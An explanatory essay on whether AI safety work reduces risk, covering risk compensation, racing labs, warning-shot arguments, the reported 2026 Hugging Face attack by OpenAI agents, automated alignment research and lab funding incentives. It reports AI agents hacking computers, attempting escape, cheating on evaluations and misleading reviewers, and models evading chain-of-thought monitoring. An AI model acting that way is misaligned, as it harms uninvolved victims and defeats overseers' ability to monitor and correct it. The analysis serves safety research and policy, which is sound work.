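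A forum post, *Notes on risk compensation*, applies the idea to a single lab with no rivals. The lab chooses *C*, how capable a system to deploy, after other people have done an amount *S* of safety work. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with more safety work. The lab values a catastrophe at zero, life without AI at *k*, and survival with the system at *C* + *k*. It therefore chooses the *C* that maximizes (C + k) × e^(−C/S), which is S − k, or zero if *S* is less than *k*.

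If *k* is zero, the lab considers life without AI no better than catastrophe. It then raises *C* in proportion to *S*, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is positive, which is more plausible, safety work beyond *S* = *k* makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows this for *k* = 1, along with a version in which the lab gains nothing from raising *C* above 1.

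| Safety work (*S*) | *C* with no ceiling | Risk of catastrophe | *C* with a ceiling of 1 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1 | 22% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 1 | 12% |

Aviation resembles the version with a ceiling. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying so common that accidents increased. Later improvements mostly reduced the danger, because airlines have little to gain from flying more recklessly.

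The table's percentages are not forecasts. The post's author expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, partly because people take time to respond to a safety improvement. But overconfidence can make the problem worse. At *S* = 2, a lab that believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have will choose *C* = 3 instead of 1, which raises the risk from 39% to 78%.

A commenter replied that labs were not holding back much, so they had little caution to give up. If a lab is already going as fast as it can, a safety improvement just makes its systems safer. The author largely agreed that this was true of AI at the time, but expected more restraint once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that this has started to happen, since the company had been holding a model back and stopped doing so because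 safeguards had improved.

One paper suggests making the systems a lab would deploy anyway much safer, without making it equally attractive to deploy the more capable ones it is holding back. But safety methods matter most for the most capable systems, and the paper accepts that this can be a good reason to work on methods for them, even though labs may respond by taking more risk.

### Trading safety for speed in a race

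Competition gives a lab another reason to use up its safety gains. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each lab's performance and safety follow two equations:

- p = B × X_p^β, where *p* is performance and X_p is the compute that the lab spends on it.
- s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster and X_s is its compute for safety.

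*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of research are, and *α* and *β* measure how well they scale with compute. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of the labs' total performance. The winner gets the prize if there is no disaster, and every lab suffers a loss if there is one.

Suppose two identical labs each have safety odds of 9 to 1, which means a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and let *θ* be 2. A new safety method then doubles *A* for both labs. If they keep their performance the same, the odds rise to 18 to 1 and each lab's risk falls to about 5%. But a lab could instead raise its performance by 41%, without spending more on safety, and be as safe as before, because 1.41 squared is about 2. If only one lab does this, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59%. If both do it, the entire safety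 gain goes into performance, and each lab still has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

This example shows what the equations allow, not what the labs would necessarily choose. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) use a related model to address that choice more directly in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition in this model can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. A breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

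In the model, safety gains last when labs are already close to their maximum performance, because those labs can't trade the gains for more speed. Small improvements may therefore do more good among reckless labs than among moderately careful ones, which still have room to speed up. The gains can also last when a safety method doesn't work at higher levels of performance, since a lab that sped up would lose the benefit. But such a method is no use once somebody builds stronger systems.

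Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of subsidising one lab's compute. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, so their conclusions are patterns in the results rather than proofs. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured lab can win easily while still being careful, but a smaller one can make a disaster more likely. Helping a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes the world safer, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes it less safe. One reason is that the rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up.

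Although hiring a talented employee differs from receiving a compute subsidy, the same reasoning could apply to someone who joins Anthropic because it seems a little more careful than OpenAI. That person might make Anthropic safer but also cause OpenAI to hurry.

People do seem to take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were losing. Their general attitude to risk didn't fully explain these choices. We can't infer from a game how large the effect would be at a real lab, but the result supports the models' assumption that competition changes how much danger people will accept.

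### Preventing the warnings

A September 2026 forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that safety work can weaken the response to AI risk by preventing visible failures. The author compares society to a thermostat. A warning sign, such as the attack on Hugging Face, makes companies, governments and the public more worried, so they put more effort into safety. That effort prevents further incidents, people worry less, and the effort declines again. A charity that pays to prevent incidents may therefore achieve little in the long run, because the incidents would have persuaded others to do similar work. Society's response is also slow and imprecise, and it depends on the danger people can see, which may be much smaller than the real danger.

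The argument depends on how capable AI has become. The author divides its development into three phases:

1. AI systems couldn't take over the world even if nobody tried to contain them.
2. They could take over if nobody contained them, but existing control measures prevent it. (AI control means using restrictions and monitoring to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned.)
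3. They could take over despite those measures, so safety depends on whether they are aligned or willing to accept correction.

During phase 1, a failure can frighten governments into action while people can still stop the system. In phase 2, control becomes essential, and most warnings will be attempts that a company catches internally. By phase 3, a serious failure may be the takeover itself, with no chance to learn from it. The author therefore hopes for large warning signs early, such as an AI system that copies itself out of a company and hacks data centres and cryptocurrencies before people contain it. Such an incident might lead to a treaty.

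By this reasoning, researchers should develop control techniques now, but labs should ideally not use them until phase 2. Aligning today's models may suppress warnings without doing much for the models of phase 3. Tests that reveal misalignment raise awareness, but may also let a lab fix a problem before the public sees it. The author prefers political advocacy, research on how to verify a treaty, and ambitious alignment work that would only be useful later.

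To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose future AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which a strong treaty would halve. Suppose also that a serious but contained incident has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to the treaty. The possibility of an incident then lowers the expected risk by 0.5 percentage points. If control measures cut the chance of an incident to 10%, that reduction shrinks to 0.1 points, so the measures indirectly add 0.4 points of risk. If only one such incident in 50 would lead to a treaty, they indirectly add 0.04 points.

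Leaving control measures off also assumes that phase 2 has not begun. If there is a 1% chance that it has, and a 50% chance that uncontrolled systems would then take over, leaving them off adds half a percentage point of risk. This is more than the hidden risk the measures create, even on the optimistic assumption about treaties. The author admits that nobody may know which phase we are in, and expects the harm from suppressing warnings to be small, because smaller incidents might prompt the same safety work anyway.

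A Redwood Research essay comes close to giving the opposite advice about control measures. It favours them because outsiders can check such measures more reliably than alignment, even when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. A lab that waited for the right moment to turn them on would also have little experience with them when it needed them most.

### The reaction to the 2026 incidents

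Money and national rivalry are strong enough reasons for labs to race with or without safety research, so safety research isn't what makes them race. Another commenter on Dai's post doubted that leaders would stop even for obvious problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If visible faults don't delay a system's release, then fixing them isn't what gets it released. But if officials may ignore warning signs, the argument for allowing those signs to appear is weaker too.

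On September 10, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. If he is right, people inside OpenAI were the first to receive a warning and continued testing anyway. Lawmakers in both parties made separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

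Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, covers the hearing that followed on September 30. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless but accepted that the incident was serious.

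The warning drew political attention within about two months, but the lawmakers still disagreed about the main obstacle to a slower pace. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures, with meaningful regulation as the goal. Otherwise, an investigation may lead OpenAI to repair its test environment without making the industry more cautious about building stronger systems. The companies' response fits the thermostat comparison better than the lawmakers' does. Anthropic, for example, added new exercises to its tests and built monitors that block escape attempts.

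The incidents also hurt people who had not agreed to take the risk. The Cloud Security Alliance compares the attack with the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update disabled about 8.5 million computers. The organisations directly affected by that update had chosen to install the product, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and was "simply downwind". A researcher who withholds a working safeguard so that incidents can serve as warnings would be accepting the risk on behalf of future victims, in the hope of a political response that may not come.

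Labs can often provide a warning without letting the damage happen. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old records and published them, and outside investigators reconstructed what OpenAI's agents had done. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* reports that politicians in Germany are often shocked when its author's friend, who works in advocacy, explains the Hugging Face incident in detail. A detailed account of an attack that a monitor had stopped might shock them less, but labs could publish many such accounts, and there would be no damage to clean up.

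## Can safety research keep up with capability progress?

Even safety research with no harmful side effects can come too late. OpenAI conceded in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it can't assume its progress on safety will keep pace with its models' abilities. The same month, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability progress so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, also hope that AI models will soon do much of the safety research.

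### Measuring the gap

The gap between capability and safety is how far the strongest models exceed the capability level up to which existing safety methods work. Suppose both start at zero, and capability gains 1 unit a month while safety gains 0.6. After ten months, capability is at 10 and safety is at 6, so the gap is 4 units. If the lab then stops all capability work, safety research would take nearly seven months (4 ÷ 0.6) to catch up. The gap opens again once the lab resumes at the old rates.

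Nobody has a scale for comparing safety progress with capability progress, and a gap between them does little harm while models are weak. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive or hack well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

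The seven-month figure assumes that safety research continues at full speed without new models to study. But Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that most concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely intertwined with general AI progress. If stopping capability work halved the rate of safety progress, closing the same gap would take more than 13 months.

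The figure also assumes that capability work stops. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but staff made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

### Why safety research tends to fall behind

A capability researcher can change how a model trains and see whether its score on a set of maths problems goes up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible once people rely on it, but can't safely find out by letting it try. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AISI, says researchers must therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then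 has to judge how much the substitute reveals about the real danger. Ease of measurement also matters in training, where Pachocki reports that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

Safety researchers also have to prepare for failures that nobody has seen. Pachocki points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face respected one limit from their training and never tried to manipulate people into helping them. But they broke into computers, which went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. Rewarding good behaviour works well in situations like those in training, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of what a model will do elsewhere. OpenAI also tries to give models good values through the texts they learn from. Pachocki says these values can weaken when later training pushes a model hard towards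 difficult goals, because it learns to adapt its well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal.

Some safety research has to happen in sequence. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for a week, the test takes a week, and hiring more people won't shorten it. Testing each fix takes another week. Capability research has slow steps too, such as long training runs, but a lab can't fully examine a model until that model exists. OpenAI now asks for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which should allow some of the examination to happen earlier.

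A new model can also make old safety results useless. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. The company rewarded models for their final results and avoided judging the reasoning, so that training would give them no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. It also hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from customers, mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good. Pachocki now says that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and, as AISI also found, at solving problems without writing any.

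### Is complete safety impossible?

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, thinks safety research can't catch up. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, he argues that safety researchers look for general ways to contain AI models while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He calls this problem "interactive complexity".

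The number of possible interactions grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident could have formed about 719,000. No team could test every pair, but a team that reliably prevents agents from sending unauthorised messages doesn't need to, because it removes most of the interactions. Engineers can often make a complicated system safer by limiting what its parts can do to each other. Whether they will depends partly on how much usefulness the lab is prepared to lose.

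Ellen makes a more ambitious argument in *The control problem*, and credits its reasoning to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. It concerns machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. The steps are roughly these:

1. Such machinery has physical parts, and making and running them requires conditions that people can't survive, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
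2. The parts affect their surroundings in ways that nobody planned or tracks.
3. Effects that happen to help the parts last and multiply become more common over time, much as natural selection spreads useful traits.
4. To stop this, a control system would have to notice and correct the harmful effects while the machinery kept learning and rebuilding itself.
5. No control system can do that indefinitely, so even machinery with friendly goals eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable.

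A commenter replied that this might show that safety is impossible in practice, but not that it is logically impossible. Ellen had argued that children learn to behave because evolution prepared them to, which it hasn't done for AI. The commenter answered that alignment researchers are trying to design that preparation into AI. The commenter also argued that people can resist tempting incentives for many generations, giving the example of Hindus in India, who have never come to accept eating cows. Ellen rejected such comparisons because self-sufficient machines wouldn't depend on people the way people depend on each other. She added that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI companies.

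In another discussion of *The control problem*, a commenter objected that a powerful aligned system would deliberately choose the conditions on Earth rather than leave them to selection. Ellen replied that this assumes what he disputes, since steering the world requires feedback loops that must cope with the same complexity.

The last step of Ellen's argument is the weakest. Selection can only spread the changes that correction misses, so the outcome depends on which is faster, and Ellen doesn't show that selection must always be faster. The argument also concerns machines that no longer need humans, while today's models depend on people for chips, power stations and repairs. If he is right, a pause of any length would only postpone the disaster, and the only remedy would be never to build such machines. His simpler point about interactions is easier to accept, and it gives a reason to expect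 that each new unit of capability will take more safety work than the last.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The gap between safety research and capability progress could widen much faster if AI models take over capability research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes figures from inside the company, and OpenAI published its own in September.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
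| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter of 2026) |
| Average speed-up when Claude rewrites a small model's training code | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) |
| How often Claude picked a better next research step than a person had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
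| Work by OpenAI's research agents per day of human work | Less than 1 day (before June 2026) | 3.1 days (mid-August 2026) |

A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the third measure, so Claude is far better than people at this narrow task. The comparison of research steps is biased in Claude's favor, because Anthropic chose 129 moments when the person had taken a wrong turn. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

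OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

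In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a steady exponential that might produce "powerful AI" if it lasted another year or two. By September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an AI swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

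Outside evidence was less clear at the time. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, compared Anthropic's own benchmarking, which put its Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, with that of the independent group Epoch AI, which had found no recent speed-up as of August. Anthropic can also test models before anyone else has them. Even fully automating AI R&D might only keep progress at its current rate if computing power runs short or each new improvement takes more effort to find. But Fist and colleagues think that if progress does accelerate, the labs' monitoring could fall even further behind their models' ability to evade it.

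### Two experiments in automated safety research

If AI can speed up capability research, it may also speed up safety research. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 on the problem of how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the smarter AI. The small model judged, often wrongly, which of two chat answers people would prefer, and the larger model had to learn the task from those judgements.

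Each training method's score was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the large model to 70% scores 0.5.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. On other tasks, their best method scored 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for coding, while their second-best method made the coding results worse.

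When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The agents had exploited features of the particular models and data they were given. Some also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the large model pick that answer and ignored the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

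*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested fixes for ten actual faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip. The score combined three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

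The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. They also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose a method. Claude took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal on each of the seven faults that the people worked on. But the people had no chance to improve their plans after submitting them, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison shows that Claude can try far more ideas, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 that the researchers earned, but it doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher.

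Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65% in about 60 hours, using only 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. A lab would need this arrangement for each model to help align a stronger successor, though the score covers only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

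### Why safety may gain less from automation

Suppose AI makes some research tasks ten times faster and leaves the others unchanged. If it can speed up 80% of capability work, capability research goes about 3.6 times as fast, because the remaining 20% still takes as long. If it can speed up only half of safety work, safety research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Applying these speedups to the rates from the earlier example, capability gains 3.6 units a month and safety gains 1.1. After ten months the gap is about 25 units, and closing it takes a pause in capability research of nearly 23 months.

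Both experiments suited automation unusually well, because a computer could score every attempt. Chen and colleagues note that agents have no test to improve on when a failure is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues think that many of the most important alignment tasks have no clear measure of success, and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. If an AI is trained on people's decisions to approve or reject its research, it learns to produce work that people approve of. The remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will be errors no human would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

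Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten papers each find evidence twice as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at one in three. Automated researchers with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a lab could release a dangerous model because of such a mistake even if none of its automated researchers was trying to deceive anyone.

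In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the final experiment in alignment is to build a superintelligence and see whether it turns against people. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that capability researchers can check their work against revenue and can usually try again after a failure.

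Errors can also accumulate when labs use each model to check its successor. If each check has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are correct is only about 60%.

The AI doing the research may itself be misaligned, and could sabotage the work or deliberately do it badly. It could also fall into the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in the summer's incidents. In the August study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had just resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents were not good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of work.

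### Why it may gain as much

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he describes much of this research as similar to normal science, in which researchers form a hypothesis, run an experiment and look at the result. People have a good record of judging such work. He is less confident about conceptual research, where the main check is whether people find an argument convincing after thinking about it. But a lab could automate the experimental research first, then use a huge amount of that automated labour to develop better ways of checking the conceptual research.

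He also points out that people only need an AI they can trust to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is probably easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Capability researchers face some of the same difficulties in checking an AI's work, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. Those difficulties may also slow the automation of capability research.

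A shortage of people may be holding safety research back more than a shortage of ideas. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and cheap AI labour is the obvious remedy. That labour would help capability research less if computing power limits capability work, which OpenAI expects may increasingly happen. Safety experiments can be small, like the 30-minute runs in the August study, although Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may take many long runs to observe. If AI speeds up both kinds of research by the same factor, the pause in the example stays at nearly seven months for every ten months of progress. Safety research would have to gain about 1.7 times as much from AI as capability research does for the gap to stop growing.

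It is still unclear how much human judgement the work requires. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human researcher's idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. But its agents were creating new tests, while those in the August study were improving scores on tests that people had already chosen. Both results fit Wen and colleagues' view that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, automation will help most with the faults that researchers already know how to measure.

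A lab might build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher and still not solve alignment in time. Carlsmith takes this possibility very seriously because the same advances could already have sped up capability research, and the lab might give its automated researcher too little computing power or time to finish the work.

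## Which safety research do labs choose to fund and publish?

A lab's managers decide how many people and chips safety research gets and which problems it covers. They gain most from work that prevents embarrassing failures, satisfies customers and regulators, or produces a number they can report. They gain less from studies of systems that don't exist yet, findings that give reasons for delay, and methods that help rivals just as much. The papers labs publish mostly fit this pattern, though outsiders can see only part of the research.

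### What a lab gains from safety work

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked at how each kind of safety research affects a company's reputation, how well it can comply with regulation, and how useful its products are. Training from human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot more helpful, less offensive and less likely to produce text that breaks a law. Its benefits also arrive quickly, while debate between AI systems, which belongs to the same field, needs more years of research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use.

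Companies have less reason to study whether AI systems seek power. Most of the danger lies in future systems, so today's customers won't reward a company for reducing it. Limits on power-seeking could also make products worse, since an agent that runs a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and the limits may interfere with that.

Research on "model organisms" can create legal trouble for a company. Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study the fault and test remedies. A company that shows how deception arises gives lawmakers a reason to regulate the company. If one of its products later deceives somebody, a court may also be more likely to find it negligent, because it knew about the danger.

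Companies want safety tests, but they also want to pass them. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company could design evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests only partly solves this, because a company may prefer to hire testers whose tests are easier. Testers may then be tempted to go easy on their clients, as financial auditors sometimes are.

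Customers also punish some accidents much more than others. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor. Hugging Face couldn't do that when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets don't discipline companies enough for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the product's buyers. Lawsuits can provide some of the missing discipline, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the insurance he recommends, though his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

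He also expects AI companies to underinvest in safety research because they must pay for it up front while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a method for detecting sabotage costs $50 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of five labs. The method is worth $100 million in total, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $30 million. Spending the same $50 million to fix a fault in the lab's own product might bring in $80 million of sales, a gain of $30 million. A manager would then earn the lab more by choosing the fix, even though the detection method is worth more in total.

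An AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would also damage the reputation of every company in the industry, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the damage. Trout thinks competition for market share makes the problem worse, because it shifts research budgets towards whatever wins customers soonest.

### Would the labs have done it anyway?

If these incentives decide a lab's budget, the lab will keep paying for safety until the next improvement costs more than it brings in. A charity that funds commercially useful research may then add less to total safety spending than it gives, because the lab has less reason to pay for the same research and may cut back.

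In a simple example with invented numbers, the first week of work on a fault is worth $100,000 to a lab, and each further week is worth $1,000 less than the one before. A week of work costs $40,000, so the lab stops after about 60 weeks. A charity now pays for some extra research.

| What the charity pays for | Weeks the lab pays for | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| 20 weeks of the same work | 40 | 60 |
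| 20 weeks, half of it useful to the lab | 50 | 70 |
| 20 weeks on something the lab has no use for | 60 | 80 |

When the charity funds the same work, it only saves the lab $800,000, which the lab can spend on capability research. The charity does better to fund work no company would pay for, such as a way for governments to check that others are keeping to an AI treaty, or an ambitious approach to alignment that won't improve any current product.

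A serious incident changes how much safety work a lab will fund. If the attack on Hugging Face made each week of safety work worth $30,000 more to the lab, the lab would now pay for about 90 weeks. Safety would improve without the charity's help, but more of the work the charity could offer would be work that labs were about to do themselves.

Some of Anthropic's behaviour fits this account. It released Mythos 5 without the restraint tasks when that version proved more usable, and strengthened its tests and monitors after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability work in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. Its new fund is meant to pursue the mission in other ways, such as donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups, and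 help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund could pay for safety research that has no commercial use, but the company has not promised that it will.

The account assumes that a lab can buy as much safety research as it wants. But a shortage of researchers, like the one Wen and colleagues describe at Anthropic, may keep the lab below that amount, in which case extra work adds to the total. If automated researchers become good enough, labs will be able to buy all the commercially useful work they want, and charities will have even more reason to avoid funding research on faults that are easy to measure.

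It also matters who does the work. Suppose a test shows that a model sometimes deceives its users. A researcher who has to improve the score by Friday may train the model until the test no longer detects the deception. Another researcher, worried about existential risk, may spend the same week finding out why the model deceives people. The table counts both weeks equally, but the first researcher's work could leave the lab with a model that deceives people more skilfully.

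Finally, a company's leaders may care about safety for its own sake and pay for more of it than the market rewards. If so, when a charity funds work they would have paid for, they could spend the savings on other safety projects. Commercial incentives are therefore a better guide to which projects a lab will readily approve than to the most it will do.

### What the published papers cover

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers for work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers, read the titles and abstracts, and assigned each paper to one subject. The table gives their counts and some of the incentives they identified.

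| Subject | Papers | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive products |
| Interpretability | 19 | Appeal to technical recruits; better understanding of its models |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 10 | Products that customers can use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
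| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly less useful agents |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers, though some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger theoretical grounds for safety) | 2 | Little benefit to current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Easier compliance with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Possible regulation and lawsuits |
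| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Unclear blame when something goes wrong |

The first four subjects account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. None of the 80 is about controlling misaligned AI systems.

A count of papers is a crude measure of effort, because one paper may take two people a month and another may take a large team a year. The study also counted a paper only if its first author worked at one of the companies or it appeared on a company's website. For this and similar reasons, it missed some DeepMind work on how AI systems cooperate. The count for human feedback may be too low as well, because methods for supervising very capable models also help labs build them, so labs have a reason to keep the results private.

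Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would not gain much more incentive to work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design. The prediction about model organisms looks doubtful for Anthropic, which has since trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat and published how it behaved. Interactions between AI systems became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect this subject because nobody would know which developer to blame, but these agents all belonged to OpenAI, which therefore had a strong reason to act. Control has also gone from having no papers to being a practical concern now that agents can do expensive damage, and in both areas the incentive appeared only after the danger did.

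In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample and a broader definition of safety. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the three above plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. That was about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety in general.

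The companies neglected research on what happens after models are released. They increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before deployment, while academics had come to do almost all the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and faults that could lead to lawsuits, and found them in only 4% of the companies' papers.

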